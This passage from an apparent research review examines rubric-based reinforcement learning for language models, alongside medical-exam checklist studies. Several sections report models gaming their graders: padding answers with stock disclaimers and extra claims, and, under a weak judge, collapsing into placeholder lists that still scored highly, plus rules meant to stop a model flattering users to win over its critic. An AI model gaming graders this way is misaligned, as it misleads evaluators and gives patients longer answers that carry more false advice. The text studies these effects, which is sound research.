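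Scores rose most on the criteria that ask for safety disclaimers, by 34.9 points. These criteria carry 8.4 per cent of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the gain in the rubric score. The judges' safety rating, however, fell from 5.76 to 5.61. A sentence telling the reader to see a doctor satisfies a disclaimer criterion in almost any medical answer, whether or not it helps that particular patient.

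The gains also shrink as the required content becomes more specific. Disclaimers, which hardly vary from one question to the next, improved more than mentions of a topic, mentions more than lists, and lists more than exact assertions. This is what one would expect if the model was learning habits that earn points on any medical question. It never sees the rubric when it answers, and for a new patient it has to guess what the author listed. The surest guess is to cover more ground. (On HealthBench the four gains are nearly equal, between 8.6 and 10.8 points, so the pattern may not hold outside the training data.)

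Another result of Mahmoud and colleagues supports this reading. When they included the rubric in the untrained model's instructions, the panel scored its answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. Under the weak judge, the trained models answering without the rubric never scored above 0.38 and 0.36. The small model could already write most of the required content when told what to include, as *RuACT* also found. It lacked knowledge of the list, and training supplied only part of that knowledge. After training, the answers still earned only a third of the weight on specific assertions.

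### Longer answers and more false claims

Covering more content takes more words. In the run with the strong judge, the average answer to the medical prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers grew even more in the runs with the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science.

As the answers grew longer, they contained more factual claims and more false ones. To see which criteria were associated with this growth, Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt across eight checkpoints and subtracted the prompt's average from every measurement. Hard questions produce answers that meet fewer criteria and contain more errors, so pooling all the prompts without this subtraction makes meeting more criteria appear to go with making fewer errors.

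Among answers to the same prompt, those that met a larger share of the presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of absence-based criteria met had zero correlation with length and a slightly negative correlation with the number of false claims (−0.08).

The correlation between presence-based criteria and the error rate (the share of claims that are false) was −0.01. So answers that met more of these criteria contained more false statements because they contained more statements overall. The correlations don't show that individual claims became less reliable. This is somewhat reassuring for a reader who checks every claim, but a patient who acts on the answer still gets more false advice.

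These correlations cannot establish that the list of required content made the answers longer. Both measures increased over the same training run, and any two measures that increase together will correlate across checkpoints, even after one subtracts each prompt's average. A better test would compare runs that differ only in the rubric. The explanation is still plausible, because such a list creates an incentive to pad.

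### In what sense the answers follow a template

People who complain that rubric-trained models answer from a template may mean that the answers are longer, carry the same stock disclaimers, share heavy formatting, or list the same items. The growth in length and disclaimers is well documented, at least for one small model. Formatting is harder to judge from the same data, because the style category used by Mahmoud and colleagues combines headings and bullet points with clear language, and that category rose by only 5.7 points.

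Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe formatting more directly. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and scientific prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to questions from other benchmarks. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Sonnet reached 67.5 per cent at about step 200, then fell to about 46 per cent by step 600. The late answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science question reached the maximum length. GPT-4o-mini passed 89.5 per cent of the criteria on these answers, while Sonnet passed 46.0 per cent.

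This is the clearest published description of a template, and it is an extreme case. A careful judge could find nothing to credit in a list of placeholders, so the collapse depended on a weak judge as well as on the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues got bloated answers with the stronger judge, but the panel still found real content in them.

The rubrics themselves require some of the formatting. Yang and colleagues print RubricHub's sixteen criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a third at least two uses of each of two names for the condition, and a fourth a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors. A doctor who replied "usually between one and four, most often at two or three" would have answered the question but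 met about four of the sixteen criteria. Two of those four reward brevity and focus, which the other criteria make hard to achieve.

A second printed rubric is for a question that asks the probability of rolling a number on a die that is neither odd nor a multiple of five. The answer is one half, but the rubric requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings, and the calculation set in mathematical typesetting code. If a model trains on thousands of rubrics like these and then puts headings on everything, it has learned what they reward. Two examples don't show how common such criteria are, but they do show the narrowest kind of inclusion criteria, which fix an answer's wording and layout as well as its content.

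Length and formatting can also make one way of writing rubrics look better than another. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports training three models on rubrics from several generators and comparing their answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rubrics from a rival method, ChasingTail, produced the highest win rate, but that lead disappeared once the comparison controlled for length and style.

### Whether the answers become more alike

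The remaining sense of "template", that different answers end up with the same content, could apply in two ways. A model might give nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same question, or it might answer different questions with the same headings, order and closing advice. No published study seems to have measured either directly for rubric-trained models by comparing the items in their answers. Researchers instead infer convergence from other signs.

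One sign is entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next word. When entropy is low, few continuations are likely, so repeated answers to one question tend to resemble each other. Yang and colleagues averaged entropy over steps 300 to 600 of their science runs and compared ordinary training with rubric dropout, which leaves out a random part of each rubric at every step so that no criterion counts every time. Entropy was 0.295 with the full rubric, 0.347 with dropout, and 0.356 when they dropped criteria of similar meaning together. Dropping about half the criteria also raised the average score that the stronger judge gave late in the science runs from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent.

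Most conditions had a single run, and the entropy figures compare the methods with one another, not with the model before training. The comparison also doesn't test whether the form of the criteria matters, because all the runs drew on the same rubrics, with the same required content. The runs differed in whether the model was graded on the same criteria at every step. A fixed rubric made of prohibitions might lower entropy just as much.

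Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for creative writing in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, either with a fixed rubric or with a method that introduces one criterion at a time and compares stories in pairs. The entropy ratio was 0.73 for the fixed rubric and 0.93 for their method, which they interpret as a sign that their method preserves more of the model's variety. Their method changes both when the criteria are introduced and how the judge compares stories, so the difference has at least two possible causes. They also note that reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety in general. Without a comparison run using a different kind of reward, the fall in entropy can't be attributed to rubrics.

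Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, come closest to a direct measurement. They collected six answers to each of 32 creative-writing prompts from each of three models: an untrained model, one trained on rubrics in the ordinary way, and one trained with RISE-RL, their method, which shows the model some of the criteria it keeps missing. Another language model judged which set of six was more varied. RISE-RL gained 5.8 per cent in judged variety over the untrained model. Hou and colleagues give the result for ordinary rubric training only in a chart.

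A gain of 5.8 per cent is small. The judge rated each preference from −3 to +3, where 1 means "slightly more diverse", and the score converts this range to 0 to 1. If the untrained model scored 0.5, the gain is an average shift of about 0.17 on the judge's scale. The judge was also told to ignore similarities of plot and theme that the prompt imposed, and to look at wording, structure, viewpoint, tone and imagery. Two medical answers that give identical advice in different words could therefore count as diverse, even though this is exactly the kind of sameness that concerns critics of content lists.

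*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows several lines of models through their training and measures variety in words separately from variety in meaning. For one line's replies to story prompts, the score for variety in words rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure of words alone would have missed that fall. The reinforcement-learning stage of that line increased variety in meaning on most tasks, mainly code and summarisation, so one can't assume that this stage makes answers more alike. The study examines whole training pipelines and not rubrics in particular, but it is a reason to check for convergence before blaming rubrics for it.

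Mahmoud and colleagues also measured whether training moved the models towards the author's list. They had each model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those answers were under the same model with and without the rubric. A narrowing difference means that the model's ordinary answers are becoming more like ones written for the rubric. The difference kept narrowing to the end of training under the strong judge, but under the weak judge it stopped partway, at about the point where the panel's marks stopped improving. Since each rubric reflects what that question's author wanted, two answers to one question could become more alike while answers to different questions stayed as different as their rubrics.

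## Do content checklists mark down people who know more?

Medical schools have graded candidates by content checklist since the 1970s. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move through a series of timed stations. At many stations an actor plays a patient, and an examiner ticks off the questions the candidate asks and the steps the candidate performs. Examiners often add a global rating, a judgement of the whole performance on a scale. Institutions know beforehand which candidates have more experience, so if practising doctors score below students, either the doctors interviewed badly or the checklist left out what they did well.

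*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) tested 14 clinical clerks (medical students on placement), 14 family practice residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each participant interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients for 15 minutes each. An examiner marked the items on a content checklist as done or not done, and also gave each interview a global rating. The practising physicians earned the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores, and both differences were statistically significant.

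The usual explanation is that experts reach a diagnosis with fewer questions. Ahmed Mahmoud (a family physician in Riyadh, not the Mahmoud who ran the training experiments) gives it in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (2023). Novices collect a lot of information in no particular order and hope to find a diagnosis in it, while experts follow up cues and skip the steps that no longer matter. Suppose a patient complains of low mood and, when asked a second question, mentions that she stopped taking her thyroid tablets in the spring. An experienced doctor pursues that and may never ask about appetite, concentration or family history, which are all on the checklist. A clerk who misses the cue asks about all three and gets three ticks. The doctor loses points for leaving out what the case doesn't need, as the rewrite answer did in the database example.

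### Why the experienced doctors lost points

A follow-up study gives this explanation only weak support. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) coded every utterance in interviews by groups of the same sizes and levels of training as before. Questions made up 76 per cent of the clerks' utterances and 67 per cent of the physicians'. All the groups averaged more than one utterance every ten seconds, or at least 90 per interview. At that minimum rate, the clerks would have asked about 68 questions and the physicians about 60. The physicians' total is lower, but still much higher than if they had solved the case with a few questions. Only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups, and Hodges and colleagues concluded that the patterns were too subtle to capture by counting.

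The same figures fit another explanation, that the physicians lost points because they spent part of their 15 minutes on things the checklist didn't contain, whether or not they had already reached a diagnosis. About a third of what they said consisted of giving information, expressing empathy and summing up what the patient had told them. This takes time, and a checklist that counts questions gives no credit for it.

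Some of the clerks' advantage could also come from practice at taking exams. Ahmed Mahmoud describes an earlier experiment by McIlroy and colleagues, in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions. They scored better on the checklist and worse on the rating than students who expected a rating. Clerks and residents take exams regularly and have good reason to ask the questions a checklist rewards, unlike a family physician who last took one years ago. Training similarly leads a model to include content that tends to earn points.

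The global ratings should also be read with some caution. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, used data on 1,587 candidates in a medical licensing examination. At two stations, one physician filled in a checklist while another used a rating scale. The rating scales were more internally consistent (0.87 and 0.79, against 0.55 and 0.64 for the checklists), but their scores correlated most strongly with a separate rating of how the candidate had interacted with the patient. An examiner who likes a candidate's manner may give higher marks for everything else, so the physicians' high ratings in 1999 may partly reflect a practised bedside manner. Their low checklist scores are harder to dismiss, because the groups differed in training regardless of what any examiner thought of them.

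### The reply, and how both results can hold

The 1999 finding became close to doctrine in medical education. Wood and Pugh challenged it twenty years later in *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?* They pointed out that the claim rested mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They used a nine-station test taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years, and combined three sittings to get 27 stations. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station. Both rose equally at 13 stations, and the other 13 showed neither pattern. They concluded that checklists were as sensitive to training as ratings were at most stations.

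Both results can be true, because the two studies compared different people. Wood and Pugh's most senior candidates were still in training, whereas Hodges and colleagues reported a drop between trainees and doctors in practice. Residents who are still learning what to ask will gain ticks as they improve. Checklist scores could rise throughout residency and fall some years later, and a study of residents alone would not show the fall.

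The stations differed as well. Wood and Pugh used a progress test, in which residents of every year sit the same examination, pitched at someone who has finished training. Many of its items are presumably things that a first-year resident doesn't yet know, so knowing more earns points. A psychiatric interview may have more items that any clerk can recite. But the 1999 study had only two stations, too few to show how common such interviews are, and nobody seems to have tested practising physicians on Wood and Pugh's stations to see whether the drop appears there.

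Checklists seem to rank experts properly when experts have no reason to skip steps. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing ultrasound scans of the heart, found that the checklist and the global rating both distinguished levels of expertise. One reason, the paper suggests, is that examiners marked each item on a five-point scale rather than as done or not done. The task may matter as much, since a complete scan requires the same standard views whoever performs it.

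The broadest evidence in favour of checklists comes from a 2015 systematic review of 45 studies that used both checklists and global rating scales to assess health professionals in simulations. The review, cited in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020), found checklists better supported than earlier work had suggested. The two kinds of score had a pooled correlation of 0.76, and examiners agreed with one another about equally well on both. However, most of the studies concerned surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation or anaesthesia, where leaving out a step is usually a mistake. They provide much less evidence about interviews and advice, which are closer to what language models are asked to write.

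A high correlation doesn't rule out the 1999 pattern either. In Ahmed Mahmoud's own data on 71 final-year students, the two scores correlated at 0.858, but one examiner gave both scores at each station, which probably raised the figure. The students were all at the same stage, so the result can't show how a specialist would have scored on the same checklist.

Experts are sometimes less likely than novices to complete a particular checklist item. In *Development and validation of clinical performance assessment in simulated medical emergencies*, 11 experts completed about three quarters of the common checklist items and 7 less experienced clinicians completed about two thirds. Seven experts obtained the patient's list of medications, and no novices did. But only 4 of the 11 experts examined the patient's skin and only 5 took a temperature, while 5 of the 7 novices did each. The researchers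 removed both items from their final rubric.

Groups this small could produce such differences by chance. Even if the differences are real, they don't show whether the experts judged a temperature unnecessary or forgot to take one. Anyone who removes the items is assuming that the experts skipped them deliberately. Removing them also makes the rubric favour experts by construction, so its later success at identifying experts is weaker evidence that it measures expertise.

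### Shorter lists

If experts lose points on steps that a case doesn't require, an obvious remedy is to remove those steps from the checklist. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues tried this in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (2014), using six simulated cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items written by medical school faculty. Four clinicians picked out the items that would help decide between the competing diagnoses. For a patient with chest pain, one such item would be asking whether the pain gets worse on breathing in, because the answer helps distinguish an inflamed lung lining from a heart attack. A routine question about the patient's job usually would not be one.

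The researchers compared scores from the long and short lists for 155 fourth-year students:

| Measure | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the actors who filled in the checklist (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Item discrimination | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalisability | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Item discrimination measures how well success on one item predicts success overall. Generalisability estimates how consistent a student's score would be across other cases and conditions. Shorter tests are normally less reliable, but here every figure improved, though generalisability only slightly. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that steps performed "without thinking" don't reflect clinical reasoning and only add noise to the scores.

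The study suggests that much of a thorough list can be cut without loss. Its students were all at one level, though, so it doesn't show that short lists would put experienced doctors back at the top. A short list would penalise fewer justified omissions, but it would still give no credit for a question better than any on it.

Examiners have changed their checklists in other ways since 1999. Homer and colleagues describe stations with a median of 13 items. Some items are essential steps with higher weights, and others are groups of related actions that an examiner marks as a whole on a three-point scale. When they replaced these weights with simple ones, the overall result changed for eight candidates, 3 per cent of the total. Current rubrics for language models also use weights, but are otherwise more like the older, longer checklists.

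### How experts' own answers score

Doctors' written answers can also score low on lists compiled by other doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 2024) gave 92 American physicians up to five cases in an hour and asked open questions about what to do next. A panel of five experts had agreed on a rubric for each case over several rounds, aiming to make it as thorough as possible. Physicians using their ordinary reference sources averaged 35.7 per cent. Those who could also use GPT-4 averaged 43.0 per cent, and GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7 per cent.

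Goh and colleagues stress that their rubrics have no pass mark, because the panel gave points for every answer it considered reasonable. A score of 35.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the physicians would have treated these patients badly. Their example is a two-centimetre lung nodule found by accident. The right course might be an immediate biopsy, a scheduled biopsy, a PET scan or repeated imaging, depending on the patient's wishes, life expectancy and likelihood of returning. If each of these earns points, a physician who commits to one misses the points for the rest. Consistent with this, the physicians without GPT-4 scored 53.8 per cent on questions of factual recall, which have fewer acceptable answers, and 33.4 per cent on management decisions.

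They also worked much faster than the panel, spending under twelve minutes on each case. The panel had several rounds of discussion and two pilot groups in which to catch omissions. Some other rubric writers are told to aim for completeness. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for professional questions, instructs its writers to produce criteria that together "cover all aspects of a perfect response".

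Language models soon did far better on the same five cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reported a median of 86 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview and 34 per cent for physicians with ordinary resources. On six diagnostic cases from another study, the medians were 97 per cent for the model and 74 per cent for physicians. Newer models have long since overtaken o1-preview.

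Part of the 52-point gap on the management cases may come from length. Goh and colleagues did not penalise wrong answers, and they warn that the physicians who used GPT-4 may have scored higher only because they wrote more. The same concern applies to o1-preview, since Brodeur and colleagues reused the rubrics. Brodeur and colleagues also ran a test without a content checklist, in which two physicians graded lists of possible diagnoses for real emergency patients without knowing which lists came from a model. At triage, OpenAI's o1 found the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8 per cent of cases, compared with 54.4 and 48.1 per cent for two attending physicians. The rubrics therefore don't fully explain the model's advantage, although a longer list of diagnoses is also more likely to contain the right one.

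Holding knowledge constant shows the effect of length more clearly. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, default and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical scenarios. The median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from about 800 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' scores on physician-written criteria rose with length. Each model had the same knowledge at every length, so an answer can score low on these criteria because it leaves things out.

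Another result from Zhao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For scenarios built from real laboratory reports, some criteria required an answer to state the relevant guideline rule and name its source, while others checked whether the answer applied such a rule to the patient. All ten models did better on the second kind, averaging 0.366 for applying the evidence and 0.165 for stating it. The two sets of criteria don't always concern the same rule, but the gap is what one would expect if answers often used a rule without stating it, as practising doctors routinely do in their notes.

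### When the author of the list writes the answer

The physicians in these comparisons had not written the rubrics. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing authors against their own checklists. For that study, 47 business experts wrote 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 items. For 33 of the questions, the question writers also wrote an ideal answer, which other experts graded blind alongside answers from six models. The ideal answers met 94.9 per cent of the checklist items, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, met 54.8 per cent on the same questions.

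So authors can satisfy their own checklists almost completely when they try to write an ideal answer. But these authors knew what the graders would look for, while the models had to guess, because an automatic check rejected any question that hinted at its checklist. The authors also had to revise each question or checklist until a smaller model met no more than 60 per cent of the items, which took about 30 attempts on average. This favours items that models tend not to mention. A model could fail an item because it lacked the expertise or because it gave a sound answer that the author hadn't listed, and either kind of failure helped the question qualify as hard enough.

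The graders' other marks suggest that the checklists exaggerate the gap. On five general qualities, such as reasoning and communication, the experts' answers averaged 4.33 out of 5 and Fable 5's averaged 4.04. The difference is about 7 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 40 percentage points on the checklist. The graders did prefer the experts' answers, which came first in 74 per cent of the rankings. But the same people filled in the checklists, which may have influenced their rankings.

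One published example shows how far a checklist can depart from a judgement of quality. The task is to write a one-page memo recommending one of three expansion plans to the board of a German grocery chain. The checklist requires, among other things, capital spending for each of five years broken down by component, and the change in the group's total labour costs compared with staying out of Italy, though the task instructions request neither. One expert grader gave a model's memo 5 out of 5 for domain knowledge, actionability and communication, and 2 for reasoning, but credited it with only 2 of the 8 checklist items. The other expert thought much less of the memo but credited it with almost as many items, 1.5.

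*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics that include content missing from the answers they were drafted from. The benchmark contains 5,620 online consultations from a Chinese internet hospital. For each one, a language model drafted a rubric from the treating physician's actual reply, and other physicians had it revised until they were satisfied. Some leading models met as many of the positive criteria as the treating physicians, or more. A model can meet more only if the physicians' replies missed some of them. The physicians still scored higher overall, because the models' replies contained more of the faults that the rubrics penalise.

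### The author's answer and the author's list

These results require distinguishing the answer a rubric's author would write from the list they would compile. The answer contains what the author thinks of, has time to write and considers worth saying. The list can also include points they thought of a week later or heard from a colleague. An answer can therefore be better than any the author would have written without containing anything the author doesn't know.

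Suppose a physician spends several days compiling a 100-point rubric for a medical question. The physician's own reply to that question, written in a busy clinic, earns 60 points, and a model's reply earns 85. If the extra content helps the patient, the model's answer is better and the rubric has rewarded it, so for this pair the rubric passes even the higher-score test of headroom. But the rubric gives points only for things the physician had already thought of, so a more effective treatment that the physician has never heard of would add nothing to the score.

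A content list can thus train a model to write fuller answers than the list's author would. This may help patients a good deal, because doctors forget things and appointments can be short. The model's additions are improvements if the physician forgot the other 40 points or ran out of time, but not if the physician left them out because this patient didn't need them.

The same limit applies to a list with several authors. The five panellists who wrote each management rubric knew more together than any one of them did, so o1-preview's answers, which scored 86 per cent, could contain more than any single panellist would have written, or even known. But the score can't show that the model knew something the panel did not.

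## What do prohibitions do, alone or added to a content checklist?

A list of prohibitions, unlike a list of required content, can give full marks to a treatment or repair that its authors have never heard of. It can also give full marks to an answer that says almost nothing, so prohibitions usually appear alongside other criteria. In the main experiment that strengthened prohibitions within a content checklist, the checklist still largely determined what the model wrote.

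### When a rubric contains only prohibitions

The vague database answer would have earned full marks under the prohibition rubric even from a better judge, because a vague answer that avoids a forbidden fault deserves the credit. Crediting a vague answer is a mistake when the criterion requires content, and Fan and Yoon describe judges giving such credit to "empty assurances, generic safety advice, or defensive qualifications". *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models on visual questions, prevents vague answers from earning full marks this way by including at least one positive criterion in every rubric. It gives no credit for avoiding a listed fault and cancels credit when an answer commits one.

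Prohibitions also miss faults that nobody foresaw. Gunjal and colleagues intend their pitfalls to catch "frequent or high-risk errors", which are the ones an author is likely to know about. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bad answers pass partial checks, using problems whose correct solutions could be established independently. It calls such checks one-sided because a failed check proves a fault, while a pass means only that the check didn't find one. When the small model Qwen3-4B wrote programs for the CodeContests coding problems, 20.7 per cent of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. On another set, TACO, the figure was 64.5 per cent.

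Those tests resemble narrow prohibitions. Xu and colleagues also had the model search its own solutions to olympiad mathematics problems for mistakes, which is close to applying a broad prohibition such as "contains no errors". When the model reported a mistake, the solution was wrong 95.8 per cent of the time, but the model caught only 12.5 per cent of the wrong solutions. A stronger judge would presumably catch more. Still, the penalties from a broad prohibition can be quite reliable even when a pass is almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

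The remaining difficulty is that a rubric of prohibitions produces many ties, because nearly every competent answer gets full marks. One remedy is to widen a prohibition once it stops separating the answers. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) includes instructions for a model to do this. Under these instructions, the new wording must catch every answer the old wording caught, as well as subtler or partial forms of the same fault.

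Widening a prohibition restores some differences between answers, but it can also penalize good ones. Suppose a model widened the ban on unnecessary spending to cover indirect costs. The answer that proposes rewriting the query might then lose points because the change would take an engineer an afternoon.

### Training on penalised answers only

A separate line of experiments trained models only on failed answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this first for mathematics, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. A model attempted each of 7,500 problems eight times, and a program marked every attempt right or wrong. One run trained the model only to make the right answers more likely, and another only to make the wrong answers less likely.

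The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of test problems. Each figure is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in the given number of attempts. The figure for one attempt measures accuracy, while the figure for 256 also depends on how varied the attempts are.

| Answers used in training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
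|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone produced nearly all the gain in accuracy on MATH, and the model lost none of its ability to solve a problem given enough attempts. Training on right answers alone reduced that ability, since the model came to repeat solutions it had already found. Its entropy fell quickly, whereas entropy under penalties alone stayed close to the untrained model's. The AIME results at 256 attempts show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because the exam has only 30 problems and the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

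To explain the result, Zhu and colleagues worked out where the probability goes when training penalises a wrong answer. A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every token) a raw score, $z$, and converts the scores into probabilities, $\pi$. If the wrong answer contained the word $y$, one step of training changes the scores in these proportions:

$$\Delta z_v\propto\begin{cases}-\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v=y\\ \pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{if } v\neq y\end{cases}$$

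A penalty lowers the penalised word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, and raises every other word's logit in proportion to that word's current probability. Suppose a model is naming a remedy for the slow database and gives "replicas" a probability of 50 per cent, "caching" 30, "indexing" 15 and "rewriting" 5. It writes "replicas" and gets a penalty for needless spending. After one training step of size 1, the probabilities are about 41, 37, 17 and 5.4 per cent. "Caching" has gained almost 7 percentage points and "rewriting" less than half a point.

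So the probability goes mainly to whatever was already the model's next most likely choice. If caching breaks no prohibition, the training doesn't favour the rewritten query over it. This is better than the inclusion rubric, which would make the rewritten query less likely, but any improvement has to come from the model's existing tendencies. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as refining a model's existing knowledge rather than teaching it new behaviour.

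Later work on problems with checkable answers found limits that fit this account. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on penalties alone works in subjects where a model is already strong, but that training on right answers alone works better on logic puzzles where the model is weak. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on penalties alone merely matched a standard method over 32 attempts on one mathematics model, and concluded that the larger benefit holds only for certain models. Zhu and colleagues themselves saw performance decline after hundreds of training steps with penalties alone, but not when they also trained on right answers at a tenth of the weight.

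When every answer in a group fails, the penalties push the model away from all of them without indicating a better answer. Xu and colleagues therefore scale each penalty by the share of answers in the group that passed the checks, so a group with no passes has no effect. They never reward the passing answers, since many are wrong. Averaged over five sets of coding, logic and mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B solved 52.9 per cent within sixteen attempts after this training, compared with 48.9 per cent after GRPO and 46.9 per cent before training.

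### How far the mathematics result carries over

In these mathematics experiments, the program marks an answer wrong whenever its final result is wrong or missing, so it penalises vague replies that a rubric of prohibitions would pass. If training penalised only answers that broke a prohibition, some of the probability those answers lost would go to vague replies, which are always possible and often quite likely.

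GRPO also makes the difference larger. Zhu and colleagues switched off the step that compares each answer with its group's average, because identical penalties would otherwise cancel out. Ordinary rubric training keeps that step, so even a rubric made up entirely of prohibitions can reward an answer that has fewer faults than the others in its group and no other merit. The vague database answer got +0.82 this way.

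In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test on open-ended questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on two collections of medical questions, RJUA and CMD, and counted an answer as negative if its reward fell below its group's average. Training on negative answers alone again kept entropy higher than training on positive ones, and made the model's answers longer. But another language model, acting as judge, scored the results 0.544 on CMD, against 0.783 for training on positive answers alone and 0.649 for GRPO with both. On RJUA the scores were closer, at 0.702, 0.738 and 0.744 respectively.

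The negative-only model did better on other measures. Its answers shared more wording with the reference answers than the positive-only model's did on both collections, and a program that rates relevance to the reference also scored it higher. These measures score similarity to one stored answer, so they give little evidence of whether the model could improve on that answer. Keeping positive answers at about a fifth of the weight of negative ones gave the best results on these measures, which is similar to the mixture that worked in mathematics.

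The higher entropy therefore seems to carry over to open-ended questions, but the effect on quality is unclear. Neither experiment varied the form of the criteria. Zeng and colleagues' reward measured format, overlap with a reference, relevance and a judge's opinion, so a "negative" answer might have lost points only because it lacked the reference's content. Zhu and colleagues call their method's performance on subjective tasks an open question.

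### Prohibitions in a working model

Developers have used prohibitions alongside other criteria to grade open-ended answers. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes how the K2 model was trained on creative writing and other subjective tasks. K2 acted as its own critic, comparing pairs of its answers against several kinds of rubric. The core rubrics mostly demand qualities such as clarity, relevance and a natural flow of conversation. Two further rules, which the developers call prescriptive, are prohibitions meant to stop the model from gaming its critic. An answer must not begin by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why the answer itself is good.

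The developers warn that the system may favour answers that sound confident even when the matter is uncertain, although neither rule concerns the subject of an answer. They attribute this partly to the prohibitions on self-assessment, disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and partly to the core rubric's requirement for a single clear answer when a user wants a choice. As a result, K2 may overstate its certainty and present several points of view less often.

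The two printed rules don't mention hedging. Either the full set of prohibitions was longer, or the critic applied "explains why the response is good" broadly enough to cover remarks about why it might be bad. In either case, a rule against empty self-commentary also ended up penalising some that was useful. If a patient's symptoms fit two diseases equally well, the better answer states that the diagnosis is uncertain, and a critic that penalises hedging would rank it lower. The developers present this as a possible side effect and give no figures for how often it happens.

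### Adding prohibitions to a content checklist

Ryu and colleagues tested whether stronger prohibitions could fix a rubric that mostly lists content. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same collection of medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues, but with a different training judge. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric. With the standard reward, the trained model won only 3.1 per cent of comparisons on the medical test set and 7.1 per cent on HealthBench.

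Their first remedy raised the weight of absence-based criteria. The judge identified these criteria as it graded each answer, and was instructed to set the penalty for breaking one at least as high as what the answer could gain by including more required content. The second remedy, which they call universal rubrics, added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct and supported. The table compares both remedies with the standard reward and with several methods described below. Coverage is the weighted share of the rubric that an answer meets, and precision is the share of its sentences that GPT-5.4 judged both necessary and correct.

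| Reward | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Length (characters) | Win rate, medical test set (%) | Win rate, HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Standard | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Reweighted absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Two universal criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 | 18.5 |
| Prohibitions written for each answer | 36.8 | 39.3 | 6,699 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
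| Generic check of each sentence | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 | 44.0 | 63.4 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 | 74.1 |

Reweighting barely helped on the medical test set and did not help on HealthBench. The answers stayed almost as long as before. One likely reason is that the collection has few absence-based criteria. They carry 8.6 per cent of the weight, and tripling every one would raise their share only to about 22 per cent. Most also forbid particular faults, such as inventing an eligibility rule. Doubling the penalty for an invented rule gives a model no reason to leave out a fourth paragraph about antihistamines. Some criteria labelled absence-based also require content, so part of the extra weight rewarded including it.

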